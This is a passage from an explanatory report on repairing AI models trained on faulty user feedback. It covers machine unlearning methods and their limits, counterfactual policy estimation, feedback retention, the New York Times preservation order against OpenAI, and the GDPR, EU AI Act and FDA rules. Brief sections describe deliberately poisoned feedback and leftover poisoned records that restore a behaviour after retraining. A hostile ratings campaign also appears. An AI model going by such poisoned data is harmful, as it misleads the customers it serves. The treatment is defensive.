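If some of the feedback was bad, the developer can replay the stored records without the false ones. The most thorough method is to retrain the whole model without them, which is extremely expensive for a large model. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) puts the training of Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, at about 1.7 million GPU-hours, which would cost $3.4 million at $2 an hour.

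The shop wouldn't normally need to go back that far. Its customers' feedback was used only in the last stage of training, so it can restart from the checkpoint before that stage.

Even full retraining fails if the developer misses some of the bad records. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point this out in *Potion* for deliberately poisoned data, where the new model learns the same behaviour from the remaining poison. If the shop finds only 35 of the 50 false corrections, the other 15 may be enough to bring back the refund promise.

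Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to make removal cheaper by planning for it. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), works as follows:

1. The developer divides the data into separate shards and trains one model on each.
2. Within each shard, the model receives the data in slices, and the developer saves its weights before adding each new slice.
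3. When the system has to answer, the models vote.
4. To remove a record, the developer goes back to the weights saved before that record's slice and retrains only that shard's model.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this method was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch for 8 removals from a simple dataset of purchases. For 39 removals from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and top-five accuracy fell by 19.45 percentage points because each model had trained on so little data. Starting from models already trained on other images avoided most of that loss.

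The saving shrinks as the records spread across more shards. A single false correction affects one shard in 20. If fifty corrections are scattered at random, an average of 20 × 0.95^50, or about 1.5, shards are unaffected, so the shop would have to retrain more than 18 of its 20 models on average. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping data that the developer is likely to remove together. For example, the shop might put all feedback from new accounts in one shard, though that wouldn't have grouped the corrections from fifty honest customers.

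SISA also works poorly for language models. Voting works when the models choose between labels, but 20 language models would write 20 different answers, and the shop would have to run all 20 models. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes the overhead as prohibitive for large language models.

### Replaying a training run exactly

A developer can instead keep a single model and record its training in enough detail to repeat it. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, did this with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The system logged the order of the examples, the random seeds, the learning rates and the points at which the weights changed. It then repeated the run without letting the unwanted examples affect the weights. The resulting weights were bit-for-bit identical to those from a separate run of the same procedure.

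The log was small, at 0.037% of the size of one saved checkpoint for the largest model. The training time was the problem. The developer has to restart from before the earliest unwanted record, and if m records are scattered at random through one pass over the data, the expected share of the run to repeat is about

m / (m + 1).

On average, exact replay repeats half the training run to remove one record, 95% to remove 20 and 98% to remove 50. Removing a random 5% of the data from the largest model took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training. Exact replay is much faster if the bad feedback all arrived recently, as it might after a one-day campaign of hostile ratings.

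These runs each used a single GPU with fixed software, and Abdullah X doesn't claim the same exactness across different hardware. The method also can't repair a model whose training wasn't logged this way.

### Can a model unlearn without retraining?

Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights so that the model behaves roughly as if it had never trained on certain records. In the simplest version, gradient ascent, the developer trains the model to make the unwanted answers in those records less probable. This takes far less computation than retraining.

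Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that most work on language models described as unlearning does something else. By their definition, unlearning has succeeded only if

distance(unlearned model, model retrained without the records) ≤ τ,

where τ is a small tolerance and the distance compares the two models' weights or behaviour across many possible training runs. Many published tests check only whether the model still gives the unwanted answer. A model trained to refuse all questions about headphones would pass, although a properly retrained one would answer them correctly.

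Suppressed knowledge often remains in the model. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which people recovered it by rephrasing the question, asking in another language or training the model a little further. In a product that trains on feedback every night, a suppressed behavior could therefore return without anyone trying to revive it.

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, can also restore text that the model seemed to have forgotten. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a newer method that mostly withstands this. After quantisation to 4 bits, the model's score for recalling unwanted news articles word for word rose from 1.1 to 5.8, while its score for books stayed below 1.

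A developer who uses only the unwanted records to make the change faces a more basic obstacle. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, considered two models trained on the same datasets in different orders. In a simplified linear model, they proved that under gradient ascent the distance between the two models' predictions eventually grows at least as fast as (1 + ρ)^(2t) after t steps, for some positive ρ. At most one of them can then be close to the retrained model, and the method can't determine the training order from the unwanted records alone.

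They found the same pattern in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. After unlearning, the loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by over 20% depending on the order of training. Models were usually slowest to unlearn what they had learned last. This is a problem for repairs, because user feedback tends to come late in training. The result doesn't cover methods that also use the data the developer wants to keep.

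*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) used questions about invented authors to compare eleven current methods for making a model forget material. It tested whether each method removed the right material, preserved the model's other knowledge, hid from outsiders what had been removed, and left evidence the developer could use to show the deletion had happened. No method passed all four tests, and ten failed to preserve enough of the other knowledge.

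Tiwary and colleagues improved most of the scores by adding a step in which the original model drafts each answer and the system rejects drafts to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability. This may be acceptable as a temporary measure, but it isn't a repair, because the faulty model is still in use behind a filter.

The shop may not need to match a retrained model. Bourtoule and colleagues note that their guarantee, designed for people who want their data deleted, is far stricter than needed to undo the damage from poisoned data. The shop only needs to remove the false promise without harming other answers. But in *MUBox* (2025), a set of tests on image models, success depended heavily on the type of poisoning, and one method that worked with 2,500 mislabelled images lost accuracy with 5,000.

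Most of this evidence concerns facts, texts or labels, and a habit such as flattery may be harder to remove because no single record contains it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that testing a model can't establish that data has been removed from a system with an external memory, or that its influence won't return after later updates. Retraining from a clean checkpoint is the more dependable repair when the developer has the resources.

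### Estimating how a different policy would have done

A repair often involves choosing between policies. The shop might want to know how customers would respond if its assistant asked more clarifying questions before discussing refunds. It could run an A/B test, but Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), who worked on advertising for the search engine Bing, found that each test typically took a couple of months. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* shows how to estimate the result of such a test from existing logs.

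The method, inverse propensity estimation, is the same reweighting that developers use for ratings of an older model's answers. A propensity is the probability with which the old system chose its action. If conversation i had context x_i, action a_i and reward r_i, the estimated average reward of a new policy over n conversations is

(1/n) × sum of [r_i × P_new(a_i given x_i) / P_old(a_i given x_i)].

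Suppose the store contains 1,000 rated conversations. The old assistant asked a clarifying question in 200 of them, and customers approved of 120. It answered directly in the other 800, and customers approved of 640. A new policy would ask half the time. Each conversation with a clarifying question then has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each direct answer has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The estimated approval is

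(120 × 2.5 + 640 × 0.625) / 1,000 = (300 + 400) / 1,000 = 0.70.

The old assistant's approval was 0.76, so asking half the time looks like a mistake.

This calculation assumes that the old assistant had a 20% chance of asking in every conversation. If it asked more often when the question was ambiguous, the shop needs the probability for each conversation. The same totals could have come from these figures:

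| Customer's question | Assistant's action | Probability | Conversations | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Asked | 0.6 | 120 | 84 |
| Ambiguous | Answered | 0.4 | 80 | 28 |
| Clear | Asked | 0.1 | 80 | 36 |
| Clear | Answered | 0.9 | 720 | 612 |

With the right probabilities, the estimate for asking half the time is only 0.625. But a policy that asks whenever the question is ambiguous, and only then, scores (84/0.6 + 612/0.9)/1,000 = 0.82, well above the old assistant. Someone looking only at the overall totals would have missed this policy, which is the best option. Bottou and colleagues describe the same problem in a medical study of kidney stones. One treatment had the better overall success rate but did worse on both small and large stones, because doctors had used it mainly on the easier cases.

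### Why the logs say nothing about untried actions

Now suppose the shop considers a policy that passes 30% of conversations to a member of staff, asks a question in 10% and answers directly in 60%. The old assistant never passed a conversation to staff. Using the original totals, the formula gives

(120 × 0.1/0.2 + 640 × 0.6/0.8) / 1,000 = 0.54.

The log contains no conversations between customers and staff, so this result would be the same whether customers loved or hated talking to staff. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.54, if customers approved of none of those conversations, to 0.84, if they approved of all of them. Collecting a million more conversations from the old assistant wouldn't narrow that range.

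The weights should average about 1, but here they average (200 × 0.5 + 800 × 0.75)/1,000 = 0.7. The missing 0.3 is the share of conversations about which the log has no information. Bottou and colleagues use this gap to calculate how far the estimate could be wrong.

The error can also make an untested policy look perfect if the developer counts penalties instead of rewards. A policy that passes every customer to staff matches nothing in the log, so it has no recorded complaints and its estimated complaint rate is zero. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015), a paper on training new policies from such logs, describes this problem and avoids it by rescaling the scores so that an action with no evidence counts as the worst possible result.

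Actions that the old system rarely took cause a milder version of the problem. If the old system had a 0.1% chance of taking an action that the new policy would take half the time, a conversation with that action has a weight of 500. In a log of 1,000 conversations, a single thumbs-up on that one would raise the estimate by 0.5. Swaminathan and Joachims limit the size of the weights and penalise policies whose estimates vary widely, which favours changes that the log can support.

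For a language model, the method works better on a few broad actions than on whole answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences in them compound. If a new model makes each of 200 tokens 2% more probable, the answer's weight is 1.02^200, or about 52. The shop can sensibly use the method to compare asking, answering and passing to staff, but not to compare two wordings of a paragraph.

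To learn about a new action, the shop has to try it. It could pass a random 2% of suitable conversations to staff and record the probability each time, as long as a bad result would do little harm.

### What replay can't reproduce

Bottou and colleagues distinguish this kind of estimate from replay, which works only when the developer knows every step between the change and the result. The shop can rerun its sorting program because it has the program, but it can't use replay to find out how customers would have reacted to a repaired assistant. The stored feedback contains their reactions to what the old assistant wrote, and a repaired assistant would have written something else.

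The original fault can therefore contaminate later feedback. While checkpoint 42 was in use, customers who were promised a refund probably gave a thumbs-up, and some later complained when the shop refused to pay. If the shop removes only the fifty false corrections, the new version will still learn from those thumbs-up to promise refunds. Because each rating is stored with the version that received it, engineers can find all the reactions to checkpoint 42's answers about headphones and exclude them too.

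People also change their behaviour because of a system. Bottou and colleagues mention that showing too many irrelevant advertisements can train users to ignore advertisements, and they explicitly assume no such reaction in their estimates. Customers who received bad answers from the shop's assistant may have started phoning instead. Their later questions would be missing from the stored feedback, and replaying it would produce an assistant suited to the customers who kept using it.

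A long replay also loses the benefit of training on fresh answers. The shop can shorten the replay by starting from the latest unaffected checkpoint, then collect new ratings before training further.

The replayed version has to pass the normal release gate, with the headphone questions added permanently to its tests. Engineers should compare it with both checkpoint 41 and the faulty checkpoint 42, because a repair could remove the refund promise and still leave the assistant worse than checkpoint 41. A small release then provides users' reactions to the repaired version, which the stored feedback couldn't include. The shop can resume nightly training once those reactions look normal.

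## What does keeping all feedback cost, and what does the law require?

To repair its assistant, the shop needed old messages in the customers' own words, each with a code for the person who sent it. Engineers want to keep complete records like these permanently, since nobody can tell in advance which message will explain a future fault. Protecting privacy means keeping fewer records for less time, because a thief can steal a stored conversation, a curious employee can read it, and a court can demand it.

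Disk space is a small part of the cost of keeping all feedback. A product with a million conversations a day, at 10 kilobytes each, produces about 3.7 terabytes of text a year. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing a year's text costs about $73 a month. It costs far more to control who can read the text, find one customer's messages on request and respond to lawyers.

### A rating can preserve a whole conversation

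When a user presses thumbs-down, the large chat products attach the conversation to the rating. If someone asks about a rash, a divorce and a soup recipe in one conversation, then complains about the recipe, the company may keep all three exchanges.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists retention periods for the consumer versions of Claude. When a user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from storage within 30 days, but it keeps data submitted with feedback for five years. An earlier page, *How long do you store personal data?*, listed ten years for feedback. If automated checks flag a chat as breaking the company's rules, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years.

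OpenAI also deletes chats within 30 days of a user's request. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* lists exceptions for chats the company has already separated from the account and for security or legal obligations. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on an entire conversation if a user who has opted out of training rates an answer in it. Neither page gives a separate retention period for feedback.

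Submitting feedback can greatly extend how long Google keeps a user's chats, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in July 2026. If users turn off the setting that saves their activity, Google normally keeps their chats for 72 hours. If one of them submits feedback, Google also collects that person's last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. Once staff have reviewed this material, Google keeps it for up to three years, or 365 times as long.

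| Provider | Ordinary conversations | After the user deletes one | Conversations sent with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (consumer) | De-identified copy for up to 5 years if the user allows training | Gone from storage within 30 days | 5 years |
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | No separate period given |
| Google (Gemini) | 18 months by default | Chats that reviewers have read stay for up to 3 years | Up to 3 years after review |

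Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic removes user and customer IDs from feedback on its business products before using it, and doesn't combine it with the person's other conversations. A business can switch off the rating buttons for its staff. This prevents a trade secret from being stored because someone rated a response, but Anthropic then receives no ratings from those users.

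### The order to keep every ChatGPT log

A court can override a company's retention rules, as one did with OpenAI's in 2025. The New York Times had sued the company in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and other news organisations joined the litigation. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their work.

In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether it could instead set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world, and by May it had not told the court whether it would do either. On 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law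 required it.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order covered users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and most developers who reached the models through OpenAI's programming interface. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or developers whose contracts already barred OpenAI from storing anything. OpenAI called the demand an overreach and appealed. It put the logs in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

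The district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that, as part of his reasoning, he considered it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

That inference also implies that the surviving logs may not be typical. Suppose 2% of conversations contain copied articles, and users delete half of those but only 5% of the rest. Copied articles then appear in about 1.1% of the surviving conversations, so an investigator would underestimate the problem by almost half. Deletions can skew a feedback store in the same way, since people who regret following an assistant's advice about gambling may be especially keen to delete the conversation.

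The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended the order by agreement and released OpenAI from preserving new deletions as of 26 September. The company still had to keep what it had already saved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the news organisations had identified. For everyone else affected, chats deleted during the previous four and a half months had disappeared from view but stayed in storage.

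The news organisations also wanted some of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. They asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with personal details removed. OpenAI then proposed to run its own search of the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

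Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) summarises Stein's ruling that conversations that copied nothing could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair, and that no precedent obliged the court to choose the least intrusive method. Stein thought the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and a standing protective order were enough to protect users. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* confirms that the company complied. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs.

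The two sides still disagree about the quality of this evidence. In a July motion for sanctions, the news organisations alleged that OpenAI had deleted or compressed billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, and had blacked out so much of the sample of 20 million that it was unusable (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). By early November, the court had not yet ruled on the main question, whether the training was fair use (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

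Any developer who keeps feedback has to decide whether to compress it and how much to redact. Compressed archives are cheap to store but slow to search, and heavy redaction can remove details that an investigator needs.

### What the GDPR requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person. It covers even a trivial message about headphones if the shop can link the message to a customer.

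Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR, a company may keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. The GDPR sets no number of days, so the company has to name its purposes and justify a period for each. The same article requires purposes to be specific and explicit, so "it might be useful one day" is too vague. If 19 in 20 of the faults the shop has investigated were discovered within six months, it can defend keeping full conversations for six months much more easily than for ten years. Article 5 allows longer storage for scientific research and statistics, with safeguards, but everyday debugging may not qualify.

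Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent the company relied on. The company normally has a month to respond. It can refuse if it needs the data for legal claims or to meet a legal obligation under EU or member state law. An American court order doesn't fit the second exception easily, which may be why the October agreement treated European chats differently.

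To erase a message properly, the shop has to find every copy, including any training example made from it and any memory rule that quotes it. The provenance records that engineers use for repairs help because they list the rules and checkpoints that the message affected. Without these records, the shop might delete the original but leave the customer's words in other places.

Erasure also makes later replays less exact. If customers have withdrawn 200 of the 10,000 messages in a training batch, a replay uses only 9,800, and the old program may no longer reproduce the fault. The store should at least keep a count of the erasures in each batch, so that an engineer can tell whether a replay failed because of missing messages or a wrong diagnosis.

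### What happens to a model trained on erased feedback?

The GDPR doesn't mention model weights. The right to erasure applies to them only if they contain personal data, and European authorities have disagreed about whether they do. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model doesn't store personal data, and that a person's rights therefore apply to the system's inputs and outputs.

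The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a more cautious view in its Opinion 28/2024. It treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of anyone obtaining that data, from the weights or by prompting the model, is insignificant. The assessment must cover every method someone is reasonably likely to use. A model trained on a customer's mistaken belief about refunds would probably pass, since training leaves little in the weights about the customer, but one trained on dozens of examples containing the same home address might not. A developer can give the model the first half of an erased message and see whether it completes the rest, but even if it doesn't, another prompt might still extract the message.

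Anthropic's policy is not to train new models on deleted chats, but a deleted chat's influence remains in models already trained and in training runs under way. Removing that influence reliably would generally mean retraining from a checkpoint saved before any training on the chat.

Companies that had no right to use the data can face a stronger remedy. The Board's opinion mentions orders to delete the training data or the model itself. In the United States, Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them. In a 2021 settlement, the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, required it to delete those photos and any face recognition models it had developed from users' pictures.

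Waiting before training avoids some of this. If the shop trains only on feedback that is at least 30 days old, a message that a customer withdraws before then never affects the weights. A five-hour cycle like Cursor's leaves customers almost no time to withdraw feedback before training.

### What the partial remedies rule out

Developers can reduce the privacy risk without deleting everything. Each method, however, makes some later investigation harder or impossible.

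**Pseudonyms** replace a name with a code. If every message from a customer has the same code, an investigator can still tell whether fifty complaints came from fifty people or from one. The shop can change the codes every month so that nobody can build a long profile, but then a hostile customer who leaves ratings in January, February and March looks like three people. It would also prevent anyone from studying how a user came to depend on the assistant over a year.

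Anthropic removes the link to the user altogether before it uses feedback. An analyst who has only the de-linked copy can't count how many people made a complaint, compare what the assistant told the same person on different days, or ask that person a month later whether the advice was any good. The analyst may also be unable to find the conversation when the user wants it erased. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company doesn't have to collect extra information just to identify people, but users can supply details that let the company identify them.

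A pseudonym also leaves the text of the feedback unchanged, and a customer may have typed a name or described an unusual illness there. Under the GDPR, pseudonymised data remains personal data for a company that can match the pseudonyms to people. In a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that the same data might not be personal data for someone who has no realistic way to identify those people.

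**Separate identity keys** make it possible but difficult to trace a code back to an account. The shop keeps the list that matches codes to accounts in another system, and the two or three people who can open it must record why they did. Investigations take longer, but all remain possible until the shop deletes an entry from the list. After that, the shop can no longer contact that customer or match their old messages to new ones.

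A stricter version encrypts each customer's messages with a different key. Destroying a customer's key makes every copy of their messages unreadable, including copies in backups that would be hard to find and delete one by one. The shop then can't reread or rescore any of that customer's feedback, even if the reason for the deletion had nothing to do with the fault. While the keys exist, an engineer searching for "headphones" has to decrypt every message or keep an index, which itself reveals what people wrote.

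**Tiered retention** deletes the most sensitive parts first. The shop might keep whole conversations for 90 days, the feedback message for a year, and the fields that contain no text for five years. Two years after an update, an engineer could still see that version 3 of the sorting program labelled 600 messages as complaints. But the messages themselves would be gone, so nobody could discover that the program had mislabelled some that contained the phrase "not bad at all".

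How much this loses depends on how long faults take to surface. If the delay follows an exponential distribution with an average of m months, the share of faults that surface only after T months is

e^(−T/m).

If faults take six months on average to surface, 61% surface after the first 90 days, 14% after a year and 2% after two years. Extending retention from three months to a year therefore helps far more than extending it from two years to five. A fault that is still going on also leaves new evidence, so the shop mainly loses the record of how it started. That record was important when OpenAI traced the cause of its models' frequent mentions of goblins, which it did only several releases after the mentions first increased. The shop can suspend deletion when it opens an investigation, but this saves only the records that still exist then.

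**Aggregates** are totals that remain after the individual records are deleted, such as the number of refund complaints per week for each checkpoint. They can show that weekly complaints rose from five to 300 when checkpoint 42 came out, but engineers can't use them to find out something that nobody counted at the time, such as how many of the 300 complaints mentioned a holiday offer. Engineers also can't replay them through a corrected program.

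Totals can still expose people. If one village branch received a single complaint about a hearing aid, the staff there probably know who made it. If a total falls from 12 to 11 the day after a known customer asks for erasure, the change reveals which complaint was theirs. The usual protection is to hide or merge any group smaller than, say, ten, but reports of serious harm are often rare, so this removes some of the numbers that matter most.

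### The EU AI Act's rules on logs

By contrast, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires record-keeping. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A shop's AI assistant for refund questions would not normally count as high-risk.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates.

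Under Article 12 of the 2024 text, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people recognise dangerous situations and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The Act leaves most of the contents open, but logs for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

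Article 19 of the AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both duties apply unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR in effect sets a maximum period.

A system can comply with these articles without storing all feedback. A recruitment tool's log might show that version 41 ranked applicant 17 third at 10:02. The log does not need to include the applicant's complaint, the recruiter's remark that the ranking looked odd, or the developer's reason for ignoring that remark.

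Article 72, on monitoring after a product reaches the market, comes closer. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect, document and analyse relevant data about performance, including data that deployers may supply. That would normally include serious complaints, but the provider decides what is relevant, and the Act doesn't require it to keep every rating. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation available for ten years, so its plan for an update could still be available more than nine years after the logs of what the update did have been deleted.

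### Learning after approval in the EU

Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also address any such feedback loop.

Suppose a recruitment tool starts with a slight preference for one university. It recommends 80 of its graduates and 20 equally good ones from another. Employers hire 40% of each group, or 32 people from the first university and 8 from the second. If the tool learns from the number of successful hires, its original preference will look justified, because 80% of them came from the first university. Comparing hiring rates would correct this, but only because the tool recommended some people from both universities. If it had recommended nobody from the second, there would be no evidence that the preference was wrong. A developer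 can prevent that by having the tool recommend some applicants at random.

Under Article 43, a high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

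"We will retrain every night on user feedback" seems too loose to qualify, because it doesn't specify what will change in the system. A plan that specified which parts could change and by how much would be more likely to qualify. For instance, it might let the recruitment tool adjust how it weighs existing criteria, as long as its error rates for men and women stay within two percentage points of each other. The gradual weakening of refusals in Barez's CodeBot example would fall outside any such plan, since nobody intended it. The provider would need records of each update to show that the tool had stayed within its limits.

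### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has developed this idea in more detail. Manufacturers often need a new authorisation before significantly changing a device. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

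Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer's plan for modifying a device with AI software should describe the planned modifications, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their benefits and risks. The test protocol covers data collection, retraining, the results an update must achieve, and how the update will reach users. The manufacturer has to set these criteria beforehand and can't use the plan to release an update that fails them. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use.

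The guidance allows automatic software updates and devices that adapt to a particular hospital or patient, provided the plan describes these changes. This permits live learning in principle, but not open-ended learning, because a manufacturer can't specify tests for changes it hasn't thought of. If a doctor's correction immediately changed how a device read the next scan, the plan would have to cover that kind of change and the check it had to pass before taking effect.

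Testing also limits how often the software can be updated. Suppose it finds 95% of tumours on a scan, and the plan requires the manufacturer to show that each update finds at least 93%. With 200 confirmed tumours in the test set, the margin of error is about three percentage points, which is too wide to show this. With 1,000 it is about 1.4 points, which is narrow enough. If the partner hospitals confirm 20 tumours a day, collecting 1,000 new ones takes 50 days, so the manufacturer can test about seven updates a year on fresh cases. Reusing old cases would allow more frequent updates but make the results less reliable.

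### Regulation when each user has a different model

Advance plans work best when one company controls all the changes. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), an article for the legal site Lawfare, considers models that each user changes through everyday use. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, presented the discussion as speculative and wrote in December 2025 that no laboratory had yet released a general-purpose model that could learn from use as a person does.

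Under some laws, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, whether a model is regulated depends partly on the computing power used to train it. Wilf-Townsend argues that training compute and pre-release audits are less reliable guides to what a model can do if it gains abilities later. Some lawyers have proposed regulating developers instead of individual models, but this helps less if a model changes in important ways after it leaves the developer's control.

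Liability also becomes harder to assign. In one of Wilf-Townsend's examples, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's use of it gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but didn't intend it and probably couldn't have detected it. The developer knows far more about the risk but no longer controls the model.

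Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, and pricing life or health insurance is a high-risk use. It is less clear whether an agent modifies a tool simply by using it. A provider that planned for the tool to learn might also be responsible for failing to limit what it could learn.

To settle such a case, a court would want to know which feedback changed the model and who gave it. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring of individual users' models, and warns that this could raise privacy concerns. In the insurance case, the records that could clear or implicate the agent would also contain the clients' medical histories. If the company hosts every user's model, it can keep the records and a court can demand them, but if the model learns on the agent's own computer, the agent may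 hold the only record and has the most reason to delete it.
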